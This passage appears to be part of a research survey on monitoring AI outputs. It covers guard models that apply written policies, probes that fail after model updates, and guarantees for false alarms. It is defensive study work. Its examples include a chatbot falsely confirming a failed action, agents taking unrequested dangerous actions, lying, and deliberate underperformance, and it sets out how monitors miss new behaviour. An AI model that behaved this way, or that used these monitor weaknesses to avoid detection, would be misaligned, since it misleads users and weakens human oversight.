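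*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared several monitors on DynaBench and on AdaptiveSafety, the paper's own set of agent records paired with policies. About half the examples in each set break a rule, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

| Monitor | AdaptiveSafety, accuracy in % | DynaBench, accuracy in % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, built-in categories | 58.9 | 51.9 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 64.1 | 80.1 |
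| AdaGuard 8B | 89.5 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2, a general model | 76.1 | 83.1 |

Qwen3Guard received the policies too, but it kept using its own categories and caught only 6 of DynaBench's 267 violations, while DynaGuard caught 184. AdaGuard started from Qwen3Guard's weights, so training a guard model to apply written policies can make a large difference. But DynaGuard and AdaGuard each did better than the other on its own developers' benchmark. On AdaptiveSafety, DynaGuard flagged 45% of the records that broke no rule.

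### A new rule for an old answer

Suppose a guard model's policy bans threats and dangerous instructions. The model gives the false confirmation about the to-do list a score of 0.03, below the threshold of 0.60. After a user complains, the operator adds a rule: "The assistant must not say that an action succeeded if the record shows that it failed."

The operator then runs the same frozen model over last month's conversations. The false confirmation now scores 0.85, and the search finds other cases nobody had reported. It also flags an honest answer given after the first call failed and a second one worked. The operator changes the end of the rule to "if the last attempt failed", and the honest answer drops below the threshold.

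This works only if the monitor receives the error message along with the answer. The operator also has to rescore a sample of harmless conversations, because a threshold that flagged 1% of them under the old policy may flag more under the new one. Small differences in wording also matter. Feng, Ding and colleagues point out that a ban on attempting an action and a ban on completing it can produce different verdicts on the same failed call.

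### Does the monitor apply the rule?

A monitor may flag the right outputs without using the rule, for example because they resemble harmful text from its training. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by deleting only the rule that a conversation broke, which makes "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard 8B did so in only 36%. The comparison may favour Qwen3-4B, which caught far fewer violations to begin with. Changing the order of the rules, which should make no difference, also cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

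Training can counter this. *SingGuard* (2026) describes training on the same content under different rules, so that the label depends on the rule. AdaptiveSafety uses the same method and also changes what the agent did while keeping the policy fixed.

Long policies cause further errors. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked monitors to name every rule that a conversation broke. The policies averaged 16 rules at the easiest level and 33 at the hardest, where the rules used invented concepts that no model could have learned in training. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the monitor named exactly the right rules.

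| Policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 54.0 | 38.6 | 46.5 |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 35.3 | 2.0 | 42.3 |
| The same structure with invented concepts | 12.9 | 0.2 | 8.0 |

This measure is harsh, because a monitor that judged each of 33 rules correctly 94% of the time, with independent errors, would get all of them right in only 13% of cases. An operator who needs only an alarm, not a correct judgement on every rule, has an easier task. Still, the guard model's performance fell sharply on whole policies, which suggests checking a new rule separately, although this requires an extra run for each conversation. In the one-rule tests, the evaluators had also picked out the relevant parts of the policy for the monitor. *RePolicy* (2026) has the monitor do this itself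 by reading short descriptions of the available policies and retrieving the full text of those it selects, so a new policy helps only if the monitor selects it.

Some mistakes had little to do with length. Monitors matched keywords and missed who was speaking, so they could mistake a claim the chatbot had quoted or denied for one it was making.

### Training on other monitoring tasks

If a language model learns one monitoring task, it may also get better at tasks that are described to it later. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tested this with Qwen3 models. Each training prompt contained a description of what to look for and a text to classify, and the model learned to answer with a single token, 1 or 0. Its score is

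score = P(1) / (P(0) + P(1))

The main test was to find AI agents that took dangerous actions nobody had requested. Training on requests for help with cyberattacks gave 75% of the improvement that came from training on other agent records. If training on agent records raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90, for example, training on cyberattack requests would raise it to 0.875. Training on less similar tasks gave a smaller improvement. Cyberattack examples were still useful when they outnumbered agent records by 14 to 1.

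In a second test, monitors had to spot hidden mathematical reasoning in answers to biology questions. Training them to judge whether film reviews were positive worked surprisingly well. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the original model's very poor calibration on that dataset, so some of the gain may have little to do with recognising misbehaviour.

The training also caused two kinds of failure, which Martin and Roger call overflowing and sticking. In overflowing, a model trained to flag cyberattacks also flagged chemical harms and misinformation, although its prompt asked only about cyberattacks. In sticking, the model kept applying its old task to familiar data after the prompt had changed. When the new question was whether the user was French, it still answered "yes" to cyberattack requests, although it had answered correctly before training. Sticking is a serious problem for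 an operator who wants to add a rule about a familiar kind of conversation. A guard model that has learned to label conversations with tool calls as safe might keep doing so even when its prompt includes the rule about false confirmations.

Further training on general instructions largely corrected both failures, with only a slight loss on the original task. The order of training matters. In one experiment, the answers in 3,000 classification examples contained 3,000 tokens in total, while those in 200,000 instruction examples contained about 800 million, so shuffling the two sets together diluted the classification training. Its benefit was preserved when the classification examples came first. Most of these experiments used a single family of models and only a few tasks.

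Other results also suggest that transfer depends on similarity to the training data. Adding policies from the training part of PolicyGuardBench, a collection of web-agent records, raised the score of *UniGuard* (2026) on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3 but barely changed its scores on two others. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), training on half of the available kinds of lie raised the AUROC on those kinds from 0.60 to 0.95, but the AUROC on the other half reached only 0.70 to 0.75. More varied training data did not help. A detector trained on a model's false claim that it could not draw with text characters did transfer to deliberately bad chess moves, where the model also pretended to be less able than it was.

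### Training monitors to reason first

Developers can also train a monitor to work through the evidence before giving a verdict. Li, Zhao and Xiao trained a monitor called LPG this way. They gave a larger model the correct verdict on each training example and had it write an explanation in three stages: the user's intent, the relevant rules and the conclusion. They then trained a smaller model on these explanations. To save time, the smaller model replaces the first two stages with ten internal vectors and writes only the verdict and the rule numbers of any broken rules.

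On three benchmarks that LPG had not trained on, it had a higher F1 score than DynaGuard 4B. The lead was 10.1 points on HarmBench and 3.0 on WildGuardTest, which are both general safety tests, and 0.8 on PolicyGuardBench. Only PolicyGuardBench came with its own policies, so it was the closest of the three to applying a new rule, and LPG's lead was smallest there. The two monitors also had different training data. LPG scored 72.2% on DynaBench, and a version trained without the internal reasoning steps scored 68.1%, but LPG's training data included examples from DynaBench's training set.

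AdaGuard writes its analysis in words. It is trained first on example analyses and then with reinforcement learning, which gives the highest reward for naming exactly the rules that were broken. The second stage raised the 8B model's accuracy on DynaBench from 74.8% to 76.8%, but the 4B model's F1 score fell from 73.2% to 71.8%. The evaluation method changed slightly between the two stages, so these differences are approximate.

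Training a monitor without examples of reasoning may still improve its performance when it reasons before answering. Martin and Roger trained Qwen3-8B only to give single-token answers about cyberattacks. When the model reasoned before answering, its AUROC was 0.84 before this training and 0.94 after it.

### The price of reading the rule

Reasoning in words makes a monitor much slower. In tests by Li, Zhao and Xiao, Qwen3-4B took about 0.24 seconds per conversation without reasoning and 8.4 seconds with it, while LPG took 0.75 seconds. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computation in some recent launches. OpenAI uses small classifiers to decide which content its reasoning monitor should read. It also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a written rule is most useful before anyone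 has collected that many examples.

Probes need far less compute than language models but can miss more. At a low false-positive rate, McKenzie and colleagues' probes caught fewer high-stakes conversations than the best language model did, and Kramár and colleagues' probes missed more of the attack requests rewritten as stories than prompted Gemini did. Both teams chose what their probes should detect before training them, and neither measured what happens when an operator adds a rule later. A language model can read the new rule at once, but a probe needs new examples to learn it. The instruction that David and Fomin appended for their probe doesn't remove the need for new examples, because the probe's weights still define what it detects.

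### Undescribed and unimagined behaviour

A behaviour is undescribed if somebody suspects it but the monitor's policy doesn't cover it yet, and unimagined if nobody has thought of it. An operator can deal with an undescribed behaviour by writing a rule, often within minutes, but nobody can write a specific rule for an unimagined one. In the to-do example, the operator could write the rule only because a user had noticed the missing task and complained.

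One reply is that a general instruction, such as "flag anything deceptive", covers kinds of deception that nobody has listed. Hopkins and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They collected lies in 12 settings, including false facts, hidden abilities and agreement with users' mistakes, and asked language models whether the assistant was lying. With simple prompts, Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, much better than the smaller detectors they had trained on other kinds of lie. Smaller prompted models did much worse. Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the prompt, and even smaller models did little better than guessing.

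These figures probably overstate how well a general instruction would work in practice. Some of the models had explicit instructions to lie, and a monitor that can see those instructions can easily spot the lie. The labels were also uncertain, since a final check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them. Recall at a low false-alarm rate could also be much worse than the AUROC suggests. On MOOD, the instruction-tuned models that Feng and colleagues tested mostly caught nothing, though they were much smaller than Qwen3-235B.

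A general instruction also covers only the behaviour that the monitor classifies as falling under it. If the chatbot overlooked the error message, its false confirmation was a mistake, and a monitor looking for deception could reasonably not flag it. Martin and Roger's prompt for agent records has the monitor compare what the user requested, what the agent did and what it reported. This would cover the false confirmation whatever its cause, but not the insecure code in the car-maintenance app, where the chatbot did what the user asked and hid nothing. "Flag anything harmful" would cover both, but only if the monitor classified them as harmful, and a monitor that had never treated a behaviour as harmful might still not flag it.

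Researchers can test such instructions on behaviours that the prompt doesn't describe, as Hopkins and colleagues did, but someone has to think of each behaviour to build the test. A high score is therefore direct evidence that the monitor can detect behaviours missing from its prompt, but only indirect evidence that it can detect behaviours nobody has thought of.

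## Frozen monitors on an updated model

Fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its activations for the same words, so a monitor that reads activations can fail on text it used to score correctly. Guard models avoid this failure because they read the text itself, but they may still make errors if the updated model writes new kinds of answers.

Call the original model M and the updated one M′. Let φ_M(x) be the activations that M computes for a text x at the layer the probe reads. Developers train a probe h on φ_M(x), then apply it unchanged to φ_M′(x). The effect of the update is

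change in AUROC = AUROC of h on φ_M′(x) − AUROC of h on φ_M(x)

with both terms measured on the same labelled texts.

### Drift and erasure

An update can make a probe less accurate in two ways. In erasure, the new activations no longer contain the information the probe uses, so no probe could recover it. In drift, the activations still contain the information, but it lies in a different direction.

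A model with only two activations shows how drift works. Suppose bad outputs scatter around (1, 0) and harmless ones around (−1, 0), both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe has weights w = (1, 0), so its score depends only on the first activation. An update rotates all the activations by an angle θ, which moves the average bad output to (cos θ, sin θ). The gap between the two groups' average scores shrinks from 2 to 2 cos θ.

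| Rotation | Gap in the frozen probe's scores | AUROC, frozen probe | AUROC, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 1.73 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

At 90°, the frozen probe performs at chance, while a new probe that read the second number would do as well as the frozen one did before the update. If the update had erased the information, the new probe would also perform at chance. Researchers can therefore tell drift from erasure by training a new probe on the updated model.

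### Compression and fine-tuning

Duan tested frozen linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B across twelve kinds of update. The four monitors were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse, as distinct from requests that only look dangerous. Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. The other seven used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Three of the LoRA updates merged the added weights into the original ones, and one, called QLoRA, started from a compressed model.

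Each test cell is one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and random seed. Duan completed 2,520 of them.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

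Unlike fine-tuning, compression is meant to preserve the model's answers, which may be why it also leaves the activations nearly intact. QLoRA looks like the most damaging update, but it was tested only with safety training, while the LoRA figures average over safety, privacy and general training, so the two aren't quite comparable.

Large drops were most common for the privacy probes (57% of cells), followed by the harmfulness (36%), high-stakes (21%) and refusal probes (8%). These rates include the compressed models, which had almost no large drops. For fine-tuned models alone, the published totals imply a privacy rate between 82% and 86%. Two of the seven fine-tuning runs taught the model to remove personal information, which probably disturbed the activations the privacy probes read. But safety training left the refusal probes fairly stable, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always break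 the monitor for it.

The losses look worse at a low false-positive rate. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, while median recall at 1% false positives fell by 10 points. The recall figure is rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate allows only one or two false positives.

In nearly all these cells, the monitors scored prompts. In a small comparison of 12 cells, probes that read the model's answers lost 0.082 of AUROC and probes that read prompts lost 0.030, so monitors of outputs may degrade more than the main results suggest.

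### Evidence that the information survives

Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells, and in the median cell the new probe recovered 98.1% of the lost AUROC. For example, if an update had lowered a probe's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80, a new probe with that recovery would reach 0.898. This is good evidence for drift, although the median is little guide to the worst cells.

Other work has found similar results. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that, at all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, new probes for truth made fewer errors on the chat models than on the raw language models they came from. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four raw models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, an ordinary chat model and a distilled model. The distilled models had been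 fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger reasoning model. In all eight cases, new probes trained on the successor slightly outperformed the original probes on the original model.

The frozen probes also did well. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On the distilled models, the rotation formula predicts that a frozen probe will keep 82% to 86% of the separation between the classes, and the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probes don't use. The angle is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works. Even a small angle can be misleading. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) points out that two estimates of a direction differ by chance even when the direction hasn't moved, so their similarity means little without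 the sample size.

Oddly, distillation, a heavy intervention, did less harm than Duan's light fine-tuning. The choice of layer may partly explain this. Tsatsos used the layer that worked best in training, whereas Duan averaged over six fixed layers. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, also used the best layer and found that AUROC changed by at most 0.006 across 18 tests on released models. At other layers it dropped by up to 0.106. They consider the difference from Duan's results unexplained, since the models, data and training all differed.

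*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result from a simulation that added random noise to the inputs of a frozen toxicity classifier. The classifier's AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, which is chance level, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator watching the confidence would have noticed little. However, the noise varied randomly from one text to the next, so it destroyed information and was closer to erasure than to drift. It was also large. By the paper's formula, the noise vector that reduced the classifier to chance was more than 80% as long as the original input vector. Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may behave differently.

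### Realigning the activations

If the information has only moved, a correction can move it back. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and used the pairs of activations to fit a matrix A that turns new activations into approximations of the old ones. The paper doesn't give the fitting method, but an obvious choice is least squares:

choose A to minimise Σ ‖A φ_M′(x) − φ_M(x)‖²

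The old probe's score is then h(A φ_M′(x)). In the two-dimensional example, A is a rotation back by θ. Two texts are enough to find A if their activations point in different directions, whether or not either text is harmful. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so fitting A takes many more texts.

Duan tested realignment in 216 cells. In 105 of them, the probe's AUROC had not dropped enough to need a repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. A repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70. This standard was lenient, but the typical recovery was much better. The best realigned results for the privacy probes averaged 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Shuffling the pairs before fitting A, or using a random rotation instead, made the probes much worse.

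Whether this still counts as "without retraining" depends on where one draws the edge of the monitor. For a linear probe,

w · (A φ_M′(x)) = (Aᵀw) · φ_M′(x)

The old probe with the correction is therefore equivalent to a new probe with weights Aᵀw. In the example, Aᵀw is (cos θ, sin θ), exactly the direction in which the bad outputs now lie. The correction uses the new data to find where the old directions went, but the original labels alone still determine what counts as bad, so "without new labels" is more accurate than "without retraining".

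Realignment uses unlabelled data from the new setting, as transductive methods do, but scoring is still inductive because, once A is fixed, no output's score depends on the others. The operator needs the old model, or its stored activations, to form the pairs.

### The threshold moves too

AUROC can't show whether an old threshold still works. If an update added 1 to every score in the two-dimensional example, the AUROC would stay at 0.92, but a threshold set for 1% false positives would flag 9% of harmless outputs. Subtracting 1 instead would cut recall from 37% to 9%.

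Shire and Kim froze both the probe and its threshold, and found both kinds of error in released models. The probe's false-positive rate rose from 1.0% on the base Mistral 7B model to 15.1% on its chat version. On the next version of the chat model, recall fell from 74% to 37%. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in each case.

The false-positive rate at least doubled, or fell by at least half, in 11 of the 18 tests. Duan's criteria, which use only AUROC, flagged none of them. Eight of the 11 were among nine tests that started from raw language models and gave chat models plain text without their usual formatting, so such changes may be less common between versions of a chat model.

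The false-positive rate is easy to correct. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and used the scores to reset the threshold. In the group of nine, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. It didn't always restore recall. In one of the Mistral tests, recall was 40% before the update and 35% after the threshold was reset.

Realigning the probe did not reliably correct its false-positive rate. With A fitted by a form of least squares, the rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, including nine on models the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. With A restricted to rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13 of 27. Duan concluded that none of the 111 repaired cells needed its scores recalibrated, but judged this by AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. An operator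 who realigns a probe should therefore check the threshold as well.

The frozen probes in these studies were nearly all linear, and the models they monitored were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters. Shire and Kim also tried a small neural network, and its false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of the nine tests, compared with eight for the linear probe. Most of the updates were routine, and all of them left M′ with as many activations per layer as M. A company that switches to an entirely different model can't run the old probe on it if the number of activations per layer differs.

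### Moving a probe to a different model

Nothing makes two separately trained models order their activation dimensions the same way. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared probes trained for the same task on four model families and found that their weights were nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarities below 0.02. The models may still arrange the same information in similar ways, and researchers have tried two methods of using this similarity.

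One way to use a frozen probe on an updated model is to fit a map between the two models' activations, much as in realignment. If the matrix B turns the new model's activations into approximations of the old model's, a probe with weights w on the old model has weights Bᵀw on the new one. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on 12,800 neutral texts. Transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the new model's own probes, giving AUROCs of roughly 0.87 to 0.94. The maps fitted the test texts less well than neutral text. In an earlier test on very small models, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that transferred probes worked on most datasets but not on those about code and language.

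The other route avoids fitting a map. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes each output by the angles between its activations and those of 300 or 600 fixed texts, called anchors:

angle = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

Here u contains the output's activations from all layers, and v contains an anchor's. Every model processes the same anchors, so the list of angles always has the same length and order. Rotating all the activations together leaves the angles unchanged, so a probe trained on angles would still work in the two-dimensional example without correction. In tests modelled on Duan's, such probes also held up better than ordinary ones after compression and fine-tuning.

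The paper's probes were trained to predict whether a guard model would call an answer unsafe. On one dataset, their AUROC fell from 0.95 on the model they were trained on to 0.86 when they were moved to another. On a second dataset, it fell from 0.88 to 0.84. *Rift* reports an average of 0.93 for deception probes moved between model families, though this partly reflects the structure of the prompts.

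Transfers with the anchor method sometimes fail completely. When the method was used to move a probe for correct mathematical answers to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the probe's AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. A probe trained on that model reached about 0.79, so the information was present but the transferred probe didn't detect it. On unsafe answers, AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.88 across three unfamiliar model families. The method is meant for operators who have no labelled outputs from the new model, and they would have no direct way to tell how well a transferred probe worked.

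## What can be guaranteed about unfamiliar outputs

An operator with no labels for a new kind of output can't measure how well a monitor scores it. Several mathematical guarantees could take the place of measurement, but any such guarantee has to assume something about how new outputs relate to old ones.

### Two worlds with the same training data

The impossibility argument has three premises. The training data contain no examples from some region of possible outputs, such as conversations in which a call to an outside program fails. Nothing known in advance restricts the labels in that region. And the monitor can use only the training data and the unlabelled new outputs.

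Training data alone can't guarantee that a monitor is wrong less than half the time on outputs the data doesn't cover. Developers could collect the same training data in two worlds, one where every uncovered output is unsafe (world A) and one where every uncovered output is safe (world B). Training produces the same monitor in both worlds, so each output gets the same score. If the monitor flags 30% of the uncovered outputs, its error rate on them is 70% in world A and 30% in world B. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so in one of the worlds the monitor is wrong at least half the time. Scoring a whole batch together doesn't help, because the worlds differ only in their labels and the batch is unlabeled.

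Rankings have the same problem. If the region holds one safe and one unsafe kind of output, and which kind is unsafe differs between two worlds, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.87 in one world has an AUROC of 0.13 in the other. Moustafa and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.13 for a real probe on denials of hazardous knowledge, so the worse case can occur in practice.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved a limit on every learning method that gets labelled examples from one source and unlabelled examples from another, however much data it has. In their constructions, the second source can always be labelled so that the method has at least a 50% chance of being wrong at least half the time.

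One construction places outputs along a line, with training outputs at the odd-numbered positions and new outputs at the even-numbered ones. All the training outputs are safe, and the new ones are either all safe or all unsafe. With 1,000 outputs of each kind, any interval on the line contains almost the same share of both, so the new data look like the old. Guessing that the new outputs are safe, as most people would, requires assuming that nearby outputs share a label. That assumption fails when a false confirmation is worded like an honest one.

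### Assumptions that rule out one of the worlds

Much research on changing data assumes that the relation between features and label is stable, so the same output has the same label wherever it occurs. Researchers call this covariate shift. The assumption can fail if a company changes its rules, or if the monitor doesn't see the error message that distinguishes a false confirmation from a true one. Even when it holds, it isn't enough for a guarantee, because Worlds A and B both satisfy it and differ only in the labels of outputs that never occurred in training.

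Adding overlap between old and new data does rule out the bad world. If no output is more than Λ times as common in the new data as in the old, then

error on new outputs ≤ Λ × error on old outputs

If Λ is 50, a monitor that is wrong about 0.1% of old outputs can be wrong about at most 5% of new ones. Reaching such a low error is harder, because long texts almost never repeat exactly. Ben-David and Urner (2012) found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled and come from the new source.

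A third way out is to restrict the class of rules, for instance to linear probes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every rule in a class satisfies

error on new outputs ≤ error on old outputs + D + λ

Here D measures how much the disagreement rate between two rules in the class can differ between old and new outputs. It is the largest such difference across all pairs of rules. If two probes in the class agree on every old output but disagree on 40% of the new ones, D is at least 40%. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old error and new error that any single rule in the class can reach. If the old error is 2%, D is 10% and λ is 3%, the new error is at most 15%.

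Operators can estimate D from unlabelled outputs, with a margin of error that shrinks as the samples grow, but estimating λ requires labels for the new outputs. The impossibility theorems show that a learner needs both to be small, because each theorem constructs a case where one of the two is close to zero and every method still fails.

This fits Ying and colleagues' results on probes for truth. Their jointly trained probe succeeded, which suggests that λ was small. Narrower probes failed on sycophantic lies, which suggests that D was large, meaning that many directions, including shortcuts, fit the training data equally well but score the new lies differently. But the bound describes only the worst case. D was probably large for Fomin's probes too, because the datasets were easy to tell apart, yet the probes still ranked prompts from left-out datasets fairly well.

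Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show that giving more weight to training examples that resemble the unlabelled outputs can make a monitor less accurate. Suppose each output is a number between 0 and 1, and the training outputs are spread evenly over that range. Outputs below 0.7 or above 0.9 are unsafe, and those in between are safe. The monitor can only choose a cut-off and call everything below it unsafe. The best cut-off on the training data is 0.7, which misclassifies the top 10%.

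Now suppose all the new outputs lie above 0.9. Reweighting moves the cut-off to 1, so the monitor labels every new output unsafe. Its error falls from 100% to 0% if they are unsafe, and rises from 0% to 100% if they are safe. The rise can occur even with a stable relation, because the new outputs may lie between training outputs without matching any of them.

### Can a detector learn what is unfamiliar?

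An OOD detector's task seems easier, since it only has to flag outputs that are unlike the reference data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when a detector trained only on familiar data can succeed. A detector succeeds if, as the amount of familiar data grows, its performance approaches that of the best rule in its class for every permitted combination of familiar and unfamiliar data.

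No class of detectors that matters can guarantee good detection if familiar and unfamiliar data can be combined without restriction. One reason is that the two can overlap. Suppose short jokes make up 1% of the familiar data. The unfamiliar outputs might contain no jokes, or they might all be short jokes. A detector that accepts short jokes misses every unfamiliar output in the second case, and one that flags them raises needless false alarms in the first. The familiar data are the same in both cases, so training on them can't determine which mistake to avoid.

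Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar outputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for classes of rules with finite VC dimension, such as linear probes, when at least one rule flags each output and there is no limit to how many outputs a rule can accept. A class has finite VC dimension if there is a limit to how many outputs its rules can label in every possible way.

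For detectors built from neural networks, they find that when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 meet this condition, since there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of them. But the result applies as the amount of data grows without limit, so it guarantees little at any realistic sample size.

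A more useful condition is that every unfamiliar output lies at least some fixed distance from all familiar ones. A detector based on nearest neighbours can then succeed, provided the space is bounded and the familiar classes are learnable. A text in an unknown script might meet this condition, but insecure code that differs from ordinary code by a few tokens might not. Fang and colleagues say it is an open question whether such near cases can feasibly be detected. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a longer version of their paper, extends the impossibility results to the AUROC, so choosing a better threshold doesn't avoid them.

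These definitions are demanding because the same amount of data must suffice for every permitted case. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax this to non-uniform learnability, where the amount of data needed can depend on the case, and several of the negative results become positive. An operator may still not know whether the data in hand are enough to detect the next failure.

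### Calibrating the false alarms

Guarantees about harmless outputs are much easier to obtain. Conformal calibration starts with a frozen monitor and n harmless outputs that played no part in its training. The monitor scores them, and each new output then gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The system flags the output if p is at most α, the false-alarm limit the operator has chosen. With n = 99 and α = 1%, it flags an output only if its score is higher than all 99 calibration scores. If one calibration score were as high, p would be 2%. With n = 98, the smallest possible p-value is 1/99, slightly above 1%, so the system would never flag an output.

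The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the new harmless output together with the calibration outputs would not change their joint distribution. With 99 calibration outputs, each of the 100 outputs is then equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new one scores higher than all the others is at most 1%. The argument uses only ranks and works for any monitor, however bad. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies the method to email classifiers, also requires developers to fix the scoring function before they calibrate.

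This argument doesn't involve bad outputs, so it guarantees nothing about recall. A monitor that assigned random scores would stay within the 1% limit and catch about 1% of bad outputs. A monitor that scored every bad output below every harmless one would also stay within the limit, but it would catch no bad outputs.

Calibration can't improve a monitor's ranking of outputs or separate tied scores. Suppose a guard model gives only whole-number ratings, and 50 of the 999 harmless outputs used for calibration get the top rating. A new output with the top rating then has a p-value of 51/1,000, or 5.1%, so a system that raises an alarm only when the p-value is 1% or lower will never raise one.

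The 1% false-alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration outputs and no ties, the chance that the actual rate exceeds 2% is 0.98⁹⁹, or about 14%. With 999 outputs, the chance falls below 1%. An operator who draws an unlucky set has too many false alarms until the next calibration, because every new output is compared with the same calibration scores. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) offers a stricter method whose guarantee holds, with high probability, for the particular calibration set in use.

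Bates and colleagues also prove that ordinary conformal p-values can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Using this method to catch rare failures takes a great deal of data. Under the standard procedure, flagging 40 of a million outputs with at most 10% false discoveries requires p-values no larger than 40 × 0.1 / 1,000,000, or 0.000004. P-values that small require at least about 250,000 calibration outputs. The method also counts any output that doesn't follow the reference distribution as a "true" discovery, even a harmless conversation in a new language.

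### When exchangeability fails

If harmless traffic changes after calibration, the limit loosens. *ConformalGuard* gives the bound

false-alarm rate ≤ α + ε

where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new harmless outputs, roughly the share of traffic that would have to change to turn one into the other. If 5% of harmless conversations are of a kind missing from the calibration set, a 1% limit can become almost 6%. This is close to what would happen in practice if the monitor flagged nearly all of them, as one did with harmless Swahili. The bound is hard to use in advance, because nobody can estimate this distance accurately from samples without further assumptions.

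Experiments confirm this loss. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reordered questions from existing datasets so that later ones no longer resembled earlier ones. On school maths problems with a risk limit of 5%, a standard conformal method exceeded the limit in all ten runs for two of the orderings, with average risks of 5.4% and 14.6%. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), a guarantee on the accuracy of chatbots' statements often failed on all three datasets when the calibration data came from elsewhere. Some scoring methods that seemed robust with one language model as the scorer did worse with another, so an operator can't assume that a method will stay robust when the scorer changes.

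Changing the monitor also ends the guarantee. *ConformalGuard* recommends freezing the new scorer after any update, then collecting fresh harmless outputs and recomputing all the ranks before deployment. An adversary who adapts to the monitor breaks exchangeability and any other assumption that relates new outputs to old ones.

### Split and full calibration

The procedure described so far is split (or inductive) conformal calibration, which divides the harmless data into one part for fitting the monitor and another for calibrating it. Full (or transductive) conformal calibration uses all the harmless data for both. For each new output, it adds that output to the n harmless ones, fits the monitor to all n + 1, and ranks the new output's score among the rest.

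For example, the score could be a value's distance from the average. If the harmless values are 0, 1 and 2 and the new value is 9, the average of all four is 3 and their distances from it are 3, 2, 1 and 6. The new value has the largest distance of the four, so p = 1/4. Including the new value shifts the average towards it, but the guarantee still holds because each harmless value is included in the same way.

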